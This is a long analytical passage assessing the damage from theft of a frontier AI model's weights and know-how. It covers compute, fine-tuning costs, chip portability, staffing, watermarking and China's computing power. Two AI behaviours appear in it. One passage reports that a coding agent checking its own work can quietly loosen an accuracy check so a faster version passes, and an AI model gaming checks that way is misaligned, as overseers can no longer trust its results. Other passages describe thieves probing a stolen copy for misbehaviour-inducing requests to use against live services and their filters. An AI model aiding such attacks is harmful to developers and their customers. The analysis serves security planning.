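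Stolen weights give the thief one model to use immediately, while stolen know-how can improve every model the thief later trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have made any language model they trained much more useful.

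According to the same report, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years' worth of unpublished methods could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. This is an upper limit, because it holds only if the developer is a full two years ahead and the thief can make every method work on its own machines.

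The criminal group could do little with a method for training frontier models except sell it. The leading AI state could use the method, and might well gain more from the know-how than from the weights. The middle-sized state has too few chips to train a frontier model from scratch, but methods for refining a finished model need much less computing power, and the state could apply them to an open-weight model.

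Know-how is also the hardest part of the inventory to complete, because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in conversation. The 20 experts RAND consulted were most worried about leaks through people, including employees who talk too freely at conferences or social events. Even if a developer proves that no one copied its documents, it can't rule out that a former employee explained the method to the thief.

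### What the thief learns about the developer's other models

A developer often trains several models on similar data with similar methods, and sometimes starts one from the weights of another, so the models can share weaknesses. A thief can look for requests that make the stolen model misbehave, then try the same requests on the developer's live services. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its most capable models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, but those records would not include the requests the thief tested on the stolen copy.

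Outsiders have already done something similar, on a small scale, with published weights. They examined gpt-oss and found odd scraps of text that GPT-5, a closed model with a closely related tokenizer, misread or mistranslated. They also found signs that GPT-5's training data included phrases from adult websites.

A trick that works on the stolen model may still fail on the live service, because the filters on Fable 5 are separate AI systems that can stop the main model from responding. If the thief also copied the filters, they could practise against both together.

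Customers may be exposed too. Claude Security, a product that checks companies' code for vulnerabilities, runs on Mythos 5.1. Someone with those weights could learn which kinds of flaw the model tends to miss, then look for them in the software of companies that rely on the product.

### How marks in the weights can identify a stolen copy

Before any theft, a developer can make tiny changes to a secret selection of weights so that it can later check whether a suspicious model is the stolen one. Together, the changes spell out a code but barely affect the model's output. Brown and colleagues added such a mark to a single layer in a tenth of a second on one AI chip. Their code can record the time and origin of the copy, such as the data centre that held it. If each server's copy has a different mark, investigators can work out where and when the thief took the weights, and from that which version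 the thief has.

The mark remained fully readable after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. But this was a mild test, since repairing the small compressed model took more than 800 times as many tokens. Brown and colleagues did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. Heavy compression might erase it, because compression discards the small differences between weights that encode it. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a model is not the stolen one.

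To read the mark, the developer also needs the suspect model's weights. It may get them if the thief publishes or sells the model, or if police seize a server. If a state runs the model in secret on its own machines, the developer has nothing to examine.

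## How much computing would the thief need?

Three servers, each with eight AI chips, are enough to run the example model. A criminal group could own or rent that many, so the hardware requirement alone would stop few serious thieves. Thieves differ more in how many copies they can run at once and how much further they can train the model.

### Fitting the model into memory

A chip works quickly only with weights in its own fast memory, so the thief needs enough chips to hold the whole model:

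Memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory for each conversation

These calculations use the H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia with 141 gigabytes of memory. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, the example model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Dividing 2,000 gigabytes by 141 gives 14.2, so the thief needs at least 15 chips. H200s usually come in servers of eight.

| Precision | Size of the weights | Fewest chips | Whole servers | Memory left over |
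|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 4 TB | 29 | 4 | 512 GB |
| 8 bits | 2 TB | 15 | 2 | 256 GB |
| 4 bits | 1 TB | 8 | 1 | 128 GB |

The leftover memory determines how many conversations the model can handle at once. In each layer, the model stores two lists of numbers for every token so far, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. If the example model has 100 layers and each list contains 500 one-byte numbers, this comes to 100 kilobytes per token, or 1 gigabyte for a conversation of 10,000 tokens.

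Two servers would have room for about 250 such conversations. A third would raise the leftover memory to 1,384 gigabytes, enough for nearly 1,400. But a conversation in which the model works through a large codebase might reach 100,000 tokens, and three servers could hold only 138 of that length.

### Why many users are cheaper than one

For every token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition:

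Operations per token = 2 × active parameters

The example model needs 200 billion operations (2×10^11) per token. An H200 can in principle do nearly 2×10^15 operations a second at 8 bits, but real systems keep it busy only part of the time. If it does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, it can process 2,000 tokens a second, and the 24 chips in three servers can process 48,000. An AI agent, a system in which the model works through a task on its own, might write 50 tokens a second. By this calculation, the three servers could support at most 960 agents.

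Memory often limits a model's speed more than arithmetic does. The model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to read the weights from memory again. Vladimir Nesov calculates in the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that an H200 takes 30 milliseconds to read its whole memory. The example model's weights fill 59 per cent of the memory in three servers, so reading them takes about 18 milliseconds. A busy system could therefore give each user at most about 56 tokens a second, unless the thief has a draft model to guess several tokens ahead.

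In those 18 milliseconds, the chips can compute about 850 tokens, so about 850 conversations can share one reading of the weights. If the chips are serving only a few conversations, most of their computing power goes unused.

Sharing helps less at first when a model uses only some of its weights for each token. One conversation needs 5 per cent of the example model's weights for each token, but another probably needs a different 5 per cent. If the choice were random, 14 conversations would need about half of the weights between them, and 60 would need about 95 per cent. Further conversations would add very little to the weights that must be read. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes the same effect in DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for a single token but may have to read nearly all of them to serve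 many conversations at once.

A thief running 60 conversations at once would get about a fourteenth as much output from the three servers as a thief running 850. A small group might struggle to find enough work for its copy of the model, although it could run many agents in parallel on the same problem.

Giving each user faster answers costs more for much the same reason, because the chips then serve fewer users at once. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running another DeepSeek model on H200 chips at $0.81 per million tokens when each user gets 59 tokens a second, and $2.23 at 98 tokens a second. On the newer GB300 system, the cost rises only from $0.18 to $0.28. These are costs for a very large company that owns its chips, so most thieves would pay more.

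### What real services achieve

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures that DeepSeek published for 24 hours of its own service in February 2025. Each eight-chip server could either process about 73,700 input tokens a second or generate about 14,800 output tokens a second. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so generating output at that speed takes 1.4×10^14 useful operations a second per chip, about a third of the 4×10^14 assumed above.

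The example model has 2.7 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's. At DeepSeek's efficiency, its three servers would generate about 16,400 tokens a second, enough for 330 agents rather than 960.

Agents also have to read. DeepSeek's users sent 608 billion tokens that day and received 168 billion. At the speeds above, reading took 42 per cent of the servers' time and writing 58 per cent. If the thief's agents read and write in the same proportions, the three servers can write only 9,500 tokens a second. That supports about 190 agents, a fifth of the original maximum.

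Even 190 could be an overestimate for a small thief. DeepSeek spread its work over more than 200 servers, and each user received only 20 to 22 tokens a second. The average conversation had about 5,000 tokens in working memory, far fewer than an agent on a long task would need. DeepSeek also reused stored results for 56 per cent of the input, which reduced the processing required.

But software has improved since then. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system that ran free software on 96 H100 chips, the H200's predecessor. Each server generated 22,300 tokens a second, about 50% more than DeepSeek's own. A thief could download the same software, but would need 12 servers to reproduce the setup.

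Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured a newer model with 1.6 trillion parameters, close to the size of the example model. On Nvidia's B200 chips, at 50 tokens a second per user, a data centre could process almost 500,000 tokens a second for each megawatt of power. Better software alone had raised this from 300,000 in about six weeks. Each chip takes 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overheads, so it could process about 1,085 tokens a second, or serve 22 users. The number of users would be lower if the 500,000 includes input tokens.

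A thief without its own chips can rent them. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the example model would need four servers, or 32 chips. At $2.74 each, the chips would cost $88 an hour, or about $770,000 a year. With DeepSeek's efficiency and mix of input and output tokens, a million output tokens would cost about $1.90, less than half the $5 implied by RAND's 2024 price.

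Newer chips are faster but cost much more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. A thief short of money might well choose older chips.

### How many agents could each thief run?

The table gives each of the three thieves a definite number of chips, all equivalent to an H200 and all running the stolen model.

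| Thief | Chips | Copies, at three servers each | Agents, theoretical ceiling | Agents, at DeepSeek's efficiency | Output tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 24 | 1 | 960 | 190 | 0.8 billion |
| Middle-sized state | 3,000 | 125 | 120,000 | 24,000 | 100 billion |
| Leading AI state | 300,000 | 12,500 | 12 million | 2.4 million | 10 trillion |

The criminal group could be in a weaker position than the table suggests if its servers contain cheaper chips. It would need 84 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and the cards would exchange data slowly. A single H200 server could run a 4-bit copy, but the 128 gigabytes left over would hold only about a dozen long conversations.

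The middle-sized state could produce about 60 per cent as much text each day as DeepSeek's public service did in February 2025, and with a larger model. That would be enough to give thousands of officials an assistant or to read a great many intercepted messages, but the chips' existing users would have to give them up. With only a tenth of the chips, the state could still run 2,400 agents.

### How much computing does China have?

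China is the most obvious example of a leading AI state other than the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations have access to computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The 300,000 H200s in the table are about a tenth of that, since an H200 does arithmetic no faster than an H100.

| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents |
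|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 |

The largest category is also the most uncertain, because Chinese companies use data centres in South-East Asia and elsewhere, and cloud providers don't publish how much of their capacity these companies use. ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on the computing China needs to train and serve its models, that also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates could still be far off.

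H100 equivalents compare chips only by arithmetic speed, so they can understate how well a country can run a stolen model. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is slow at arithmetic but reads its memory quickly. China bought about 1.5 million H20s. ChinaTalk counts them as 224,000 H100s but notes that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for serving a model. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise the total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million.

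Some individual sites have many times the computing power of the middle-sized state. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on November 6, estimates that the Chinese company Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI, a research group, bases its estimates on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and information about the chips. The site had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 in early 2028. An assessor who relies on last year's count could therefore use a figure that is several times too low.

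At DeepSeek's efficiency, the Horinger site could run about 640,000 agents on the example model. This assumes that Huawei's chips perform as well as their specifications suggest and that the thief can do the engineering work needed to move the model onto them. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum discussion, puts Huawei's system at about half the cost-efficiency of the systems available to American companies. A government that wants the model for espionage may not care much about the extra cost.

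Fast memory may be a harder limit for China than money. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much fast memory available for its chips as Huawei in 2026, though the gap could narrow to 11 times by 2028. Chips have to hold a model's weights in this memory and reread them constantly, so a shortage limits how much a country can use a stolen model.

American export policy could quickly change how much computing power is available in China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if the United States allowed three million H200 chips to go to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A damage assessment should therefore state which export rules it assumes.

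### How large are real frontier models?

Developers know the size of their own models, but outside analysts have to guess, and their guesses differ by a factor of nearly ten. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* put two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at around 200 billion and 400 billion parameters respectively. Models have probably grown again since. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, as saying that Grok 3 and 4 have 3 trillion parameters and Grok 5 has 6 trillion.

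Bojie Li, in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), tried to infer models' sizes from their factual knowledge. Models can become more efficient at learning general skills such as programming, but they have to store obscure facts, such as the year a small university opened, in their weights. Li tested 89 open-weight models of known size on 1,400 factual questions, fitted a line to the results, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. The estimates were 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6.

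In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis and estimated only 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They found that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li's program also replaced negative scores with zero. This raised the scores of small models, which often guess wrongly, and made it seem that a model had to be much larger to score slightly higher. Benjamin and Lawrence still think the basic idea is sound, but they don't treat their own figure as reliable either.

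The method also estimates only total parameters and is much less informative about active ones. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 10 trillion parameters for the largest models of 2026, with 1.3 trillion active, based on what current hardware could serve at a reasonable speed.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on December 4 that it had trained most of the Claude models released this year with no more than 10^26 operations, including the later stages of training. In a reply there, Nesov lowered an earlier estimate of the active parameters in the Claude Opus 4 series from 650 billion to about 450 billion.

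If the stolen model has 10 trillion parameters, the criminal group can't run it even at 4 bits, because the weights alone would fill 36 chips. The middle-sized state could still run it, but with 1.3 trillion parameters active it could support only about 1,800 agents instead of 24,000. An outside analyst should therefore give a range, while the developer can use the real numbers.

### What fine-tuning would take

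Training takes more computation per token than inference. The model first processes the text, which takes 2 operations per active parameter, then works out how to adjust each weight, which takes about 4 more:

Operations for fine-tuning = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens takes 6×10^19 operations. The criminal group's 24 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, could finish in about an hour and three-quarters. Renting H100s for this much computation costs about $114 at the October price. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take a minute.

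The harder requirement is memory. The usual way to fine-tune all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for the latest adjustment to it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that tiny adjustments don't disappear in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past adjustments, which keep the training stable

For the example model, that comes to 32 terabytes, or 227 chips, before counting memory for the training text. Only 5 per cent of the weights are active for each token, but this does not reduce the total, because different tokens use different weights and all of them may need adjusting. The middle-sized state could easily find 227 chips, but the criminal group could not unless it rented them. The group could move some of the data to cheaper, slower memory, but the work would take much longer.

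Most thieves could avoid the problem by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation, the thief adds two thin grids of numbers beside each large grid of weights. Multiplying the two thin grids together produces a correction for the whole large grid. A grid of 10,000 by 10,000 has 100 million numbers, while thin grids of 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000 have 320,000 in total.

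If the add-on is the same small fraction of the example model, it has 6.4 billion parameters and needs about 100 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. The frozen weights need only 2 terabytes at 8 bits each, so everything fits in the criminal group's three servers. The thief also avoids about a third of the computation, since it doesn't have to calculate adjustments to the frozen weights. But an add-on works less well for teaching a model a large body of new knowledge than for changing its style or teaching it a narrow task.

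### What repairing a compressed copy would take

Brown and colleagues used 1 billion tokens to repair a compressed copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The criminal group's chips would take about 17 hours to process the same number of tokens with the example model, if they had enough memory.

But a larger model may need more repair. If the number of tokens has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, the example model would need 1.3 trillion tokens. That would take the criminal group 2.6 years and the middle-sized state 8 days. Brown and colleagues found evidence that large models may be easier to compress, which suggests that the true figure is closer to 1 billion tokens, but nobody seems to have tested this on a frontier model. Brown and colleagues also adjusted the whole model rather than training an add-on, so the criminal group may not be able to use their method on its own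 servers.

### Why reinforcement learning is different

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the stage in which Anthropic's models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A thief might use it to make a stolen model better at hacking a particular kind of system.

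Training the model on its own attempts at practice tasks takes far more computing than ordinary fine-tuning because the model has to generate the training material. If the thief has 100,000 tasks and the model attempts each one 64 times, writing 20,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 128 billion tokens. At DeepSeek's generation speed, the criminal group would need 90 days to generate them and another 93 days to train on them. The middle-sized state could do both in about a day and a half.

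Developers' own runs may be much larger. If Anthropic spent a tenth of a model's 10^26 operations on reinforcement learning, that would be 10^25 operations, about 100 times as many as in the example above.

| Task | Operations | Criminal group | Middle-sized state | Leading AI state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 6×10^19 | 1.7 hours | About a minute | Seconds |
| Repair with 1 billion tokens | 6×10^20 | 17 hours, if it had the memory | 8 minutes | Seconds |
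| Repair with 1.3 trillion tokens | 8×10^23 | 2.6 years | 8 days | 2 hours |
| Reinforcement learning for one skill | 10^23 | 6 months | 1.5 days | Under an hour |
| Reinforcement learning at a developer's scale | 10^25 | About 50 years | 5 months | 1.5 days |

These times assume that the work divides perfectly among all the chips, an assumption that is least realistic for the leading AI state. Reinforcement learning runs in rounds, and the thief can't finish a round until the model has completed its attempts. At 50 tokens a second, an attempt of 20,000 tokens takes nearly 7 minutes, so 200 rounds would take almost a day on any number of chips.

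### Do high running costs make stolen weights less valuable?

Developers can improve a model's answers by spending more on training it or by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Ord estimates that using ten times as much computing for each use often helps about as much as using three to ten times as much in the main stage of training.

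Ord asks what would happen if developers stopped increasing training compute at about the level used for GPT-4 and spent 100 times as much on inference instead. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training another model of that size, which was falling about fourfold a year. A thief that wanted to use the model as widely as a leading company does would spend far more on inference than it had saved on training.

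If every task took 100 times as many tokens, the criminal group could handle about 2 tasks at once instead of 190, the middle-sized state 240 instead of 24,000, and the leading AI state 24,000 instead of 2.4 million. The criminal group could skip the extra computation but would get worse answers. By Ord's rule of thumb, its model would perform as if the developer had trained it with about a twenty-fifth of the computing power.

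One of Ord's assumptions now looks wrong. OpenAI published a chart of how well its models predict text after the main stage of training, and Kaplan responded with a similar chart for Anthropic's models. Both companies' models have kept improving on this measure, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning or on how long a model computes before it answers. The weights have therefore become more valuable to steal, whatever they cost to run.

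Developers can also use heavy inference during training so that the finished model needs less of it. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. It used its own guesses to search thousands of possible moves, then trained itself to predict the result of the search directly. After many repetitions, it could quickly find good moves that had once required a long search. A thief who stole a language model trained this way would get the benefit of that computation without paying for it.

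Ord's argument is strongest where the thief needs a lot of output. A company that wants to sell access to a stolen model, or a state that wants it to do the work of thousands of analysts, has to pay for all those tokens. Ord also expects longer computation to help most when a task takes people a long time and the answer is easy to check. Finding software flaws often meets both conditions, so the middle-sized state's chips would limit how many targets it could examine thoroughly.

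But some of the most dangerous uses need very few tokens. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon may need only clear instructions and advice when an experiment fails. Suppose such a project involves 1,000 questions and the model uses 20,000 tokens on each. The criminal group's three servers could answer them all in 35 minutes, for about $38 at the rental prices above. Even if each question took 100 times as many tokens, the servers would finish in two and a half days, for about $3,800.

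## What skills and software would the thief need?

A thief with the weights and enough chips still needs people who can turn the files into a working system. If the model has a familiar design and runs on Nvidia chips, one good engineer could probably get it running with free software. If the design is secret and the developer built the model for non-Nvidia chips, the thief would need a team and might still end up with a model that seems to work but is subtly wrong.

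### Six jobs between the file and a working system

| Job | Who does it | How routine is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the model's design | A researcher who has built large models | Trivial with the developer's code or settings file, otherwise detective work |
| Write or adapt serving software | An engineer who writes low-level code for AI chips | Routine for published designs, slow for new kinds of component |
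| Split the model across chips | An engineer who runs large computing clusters | Routine on Nvidia chips, fragile on some others |
| Match the input format | Any competent machine-learning engineer | Easy with the developer's tokenizer |
| Rebuild the agent software | Programmers who know the task, such as hackers | Good free versions exist for programming, fewer for specialised work |
| Check that the model performs as it did for its owner | A specialist in testing models | Many tests are public, but the right answers may not be |

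The weights reveal only part of a model's design. In many large models, each layer contains hundreds of small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The weights show how many experts there are, but not how many the router should pick. Developers keep that number and others like it in a small settings file. A thief without the file could try several values and keep whichever makes the model best at predicting ordinary text.

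A thief who had to guess ten settings, each with five plausible values, would need only 50 trials if each setting could be tested separately. If the model produced gibberish until all ten were right, the thief would have nearly 10 million combinations to try. Most real cases are probably much closer to 50, because many wrong settings make a model worse without breaking it.

New components are harder, because the thief has to guess a formula instead of a number. DeepSeek V4, for example, stores a compressed record of the conversation. Shan and colleagues explain that some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and others merge every 128, and that the layers merging every 4 also select which entries to read. DeepSeek published a paper on how this works, but someone with only the weights would find unfamiliar blocks of numbers and have to work out what they were for.

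The input format is easier. Besides the tokenizer, the thief needs the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and the layout the model uses to call tools. A model will usually still answer if the thief gets these slightly wrong, but its answers may be worse.

The last job, checking that the copy performs like the original, is therefore important. AISBench's *Evaluating DeepSeek-R1's Mathematical Capabilities Based on Ascend 800I-A2* shows how a legitimate user does this on Huawei chips. The target is to match DeepSeek's official scores to within one question on a mathematics competition and half a percentage point on a larger test. A thief could also compare the copy's results with the developer's published scores, or put the same questions to the real model through a paid account. If the developer never released the model, the thief could make the comparison only by stealing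 the internal test results too.

### How quickly does public software support a new design?

The two best-known free serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia chips on the day of its release in April 2026, according to Shan and colleagues. Huawei's chips could also run it that day. TrendForce notes that other companies' chips used to lag behind Nvidia's by months.

A thief can't count on the same speed with a secret design. Huawei said it had coordinated closely with DeepSeek to get V4 working on all its chips (Quartz, 2026). A thief can't get that kind of help from the developer, and can hardly ask about a stolen model on a public forum.

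Even skilled engineers with full documentation make serious mistakes. Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, was written for models in which one dimension was 4,096, but V4 Pro needed 7,168. When this mismatch produced an error message, Nvidia's engineers removed the check that triggered it. For more than a week, the program then ran without crashing but produced corrupted output under its default settings, until Shan and colleagues fixed the problem.

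Support is slower and patchier for less common hardware. *EngineAgent* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at four programs that run small models on phones. When these programs added support for a new model, it took between 0 and 30 days, but three of the four didn't support one model released in May. Adding another model to one of the programs meant changing 42 files and more than 4,200 lines of code.

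Getting a model to run is also much easier than getting it to run fast. On chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, DeepSeek V4 Pro at first produced 20 tokens a second per chip. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that 26 days later it produced 2,256, after 31 software changes by a team with four main contributors. The improvement is about 33-fold if measured from the first day's best figure of 67, which was reached only at a speed per user too slow for real use. AMD's chip was still about five times slower than Nvidia's B200, which SemiAnalysis attributes to software, since AMD's chip has more memory and slightly more arithmetic speed.

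The number of agents a thief can run therefore depends on skill as well as computing power. With software a hundred times slower than DeepSeek's, the criminal group's three servers would support about 2 agents instead of 190.

### Moving a model to another company's chips

The weights are only numbers, so they can move to any chip with enough memory, but the code that runs the model is much less portable. Each operation in the model needs a kernel, a small program tuned to the layout of a particular chip. *KForge* (2026), which tests AI systems that write kernels, warns that moving a kernel to a different chip is "rarely a syntactic translation".

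*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that handles text and images and runs entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Its developers had to add only one line to each program to redirect commands meant for Nvidia chips, and the trained weights loaded unchanged. But they had to rebuild part of the code that produces images, as well as the code that runs the model's experts, because the original kernel for the experts was written for a different system.

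*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) gives the best account of what can go wrong. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Both worked only after twelve patches to the public serving software. Yu also had to switch off several features that speed up the model because they caused errors or crashes. The chips sometimes failed under load, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it if necessary. One version worked best with about four streams of requests at once, and its total output fell with six.

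Some of the worst faults produced no error message. One version was so large that Yu had to split its layers between two groups of chips, and the software corrupted the output by merging several streams of numbers as they passed from one group to the other. Yu recommends comparing the model's internal numbers, layer by layer, with those from a version known to be correct, which a thief who stole only the weights would not have.

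Yu's model had a public design and its weights were free to download, so a secret model would have been harder. But Yu used an older chip and warns that later software may fix many of the faults.

DeepSeek itself has had much better results. In December 2026 it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash for customers on Huawei's newer Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over two hours, with requests averaging about 98,000 tokens of input, the system produced about 138 tokens a second for each request and typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds.

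Those speeds depended heavily on reusing stored results. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026), the system had already processed 97.2 per cent of the input, leaving only about 2,700 new tokens in an average request. A thief running agents could benefit in the same way, since an agent rereads the same growing conversation at every step, but one translating a stream of intercepted messages would benefit much less. DeepSeek also compared the Ascend with an unnamed competing chip, which processed input three times as fast and generated output 2.4 times as fast, measured per chip.

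Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software "already mature", which is hard to reconcile with Yu's twelve patches. The two accounts probably differ because DeepSeek has engineers who can write their own kernels for the newer chip. Shan and Patel say of Huawei and DeepSeek that "neither can do this alone". A Chinese state thief could get help from both companies. A middle-sized state that buys Ascend chips can download DeepSeek's code, which is free to use, but would have to adapt it to the stolen model by itself.

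The same chips can also adapt a model. OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China's AI self-reliance* reports that a team including Huawei used the older Ascend 910C for the later stages of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training.

Nobody seems to have published a similar account of moving a large model off Google's or Amazon's chips. Both companies have their own programming tools, so the thief would have to rewrite any kernels the developer had tuned for those chips. Moving off Amazon's chips may be getting easier, since SemiAnalysis reported in October that they now work directly with PyTorch, the framework in which most public AI code is written. Some developers use several kinds of chip, and a thief who can copy such a developer's Nvidia version of the code would not need to convert it.

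The chips the thief moves the model to probably matter more than the chips it originally ran on. Moving a model from Google's chips to Nvidia's requires rewriting code, but Nvidia's chips have the most free software, public examples and experienced engineers. Moving the same model to Huawei's chips also requires rewriting code, with less of that support available.

### How much does the agent software add?

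Specialised agent software can more than double a model's success rate on specialised work. Huang and colleagues gave AI agents 12 tasks that each involved getting a new model to run on a phone. The best general-purpose programming agent completed 4 of them. Agent software designed for this kind of work completed 9 with the same underlying models. It came with a map of the serving program's code and with tested instructions for finding faults on each type of chip.

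Written expertise can make a similar difference. *AgenticCANN* (2026) gave agents expert notes on Huawei's chips, and the share of simple kernels they could write rose from 57 to 86 per cent.

Huawei itself reports the most dramatic figures, in *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites earlier tests in which AI models wrote a working Ascend kernel on the first attempt at most 2.1 per cent of the time. Huawei's agent software, which uses existing models, passed all 1,060 standard test cases and 98 per cent of 4,240 hidden ones. The gain is smaller than it looks, because the two results come from different tests and one kernel can account for many test cases.

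All these tasks are unusually specialised, so they probably overstate what a thief would lose on ordinary programming. The thief can also use somebody else's agent software. DeepSeek designed V4 to work with Anthropic's Claude Code and with OpenClaw, another agent program, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. The loss is therefore the difference between the developer's software and the best software the thief can download or write. That difference could be close to zero for general programming, but for a task such as finding flaws in industrial control systems it might well be large until the thief's own experts had built something comparable.

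### Can AI replace the engineers?

AI can already do much of the work of writing software to run a model when the model's design is public. *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that wrote complete serving programs from scratch. For a small, popular model on an Nvidia H100, the agents' program was as fast as vLLM and SGLang after 60 rounds of improvement. For five less common combinations of model, task and hardware, the agents' programs outperformed existing software. One agent wrote the code and another checked its accuracy, because an agent that does both can quietly loosen the accuracy check to let a faster version pass.

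Expertise is also becoming easier to copy. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026) describes how SGLang's developers are writing their experience up as instructions that any coding agent can follow, for jobs such as adding kernels and diagnosing crashes. This could matter most to a thief with chips but few specialists, because some of this skill has traditionally passed from person to person, as it has in weapons programmes.

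But ordinary coding agents often fail at unfamiliar versions of the job. When Huang and colleagues tested six agents on three phone systems, only 1 of the 18 attempts succeeded. One agent stopped after an incomplete build and never tested its work on the phone. Agents built on newer models would probably do better, though the test used a public model far smaller than any worth stealing.

The successful systems had a reference to check against. Huang and colleagues counted a task as complete only if the output matched that of a working version, and Huawei's software compares every kernel with a simpler program known to be right. For a secret design, the thief has to produce the first correct version without such a reference. The thief can still measure how well the model predicts ordinary text, and agents could use that score to test thousands of guesses. But an average score can hide faults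 that appear only in very long conversations or rare situations.

The stolen model may be better at engineering than anything else the thief has, but it can't help until it is running. For AI help before then, the thief would have to rely on open-weight models or on commercial services, whose owners might notice someone asking for help with weights of unknown origin. The thief could start with a slow, simple version on a few chips, then use the model to write software that runs it faster.

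### How many people would each thief need?

These figures are rough estimates, since no one has documented a real case. They are for a thief who has the weights and the tokenizer but not the developer's serving software, and who uses coding agents for most of the routine programming.

| Thief | People needed for a first correct copy | People needed to use all its chips well |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 1–3 | 2–4 |
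| Middle-sized state with Nvidia chips | 3–8 | 15–30 |
| Middle-sized state with Huawei chips | 6–15 | 25–50 |
| Leading AI state | 5–15 | 100–300 |

The low figures for a first copy are based on the Huawei study, which lists Yu as its only author, and on AMD's software, which had four main contributors. Both projects started from a published design, so the higher figures allow for reverse engineering and more thorough checks. The criminal group's range assumes a fairly conventional design. With an unconventional one, the group would need about as many specialists as the state, and might give up or sell the weights instead.

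A thief with more chips needs more people, mainly to keep the chips running. The middle-sized state has 375 servers, and staffing one job around the clock takes about five people. Two such jobs take 10, and the rest of the team would improve the software, build agent tools and test the results. The leading AI state needs the most people but would find them most easily, because its AI companies already employ them.

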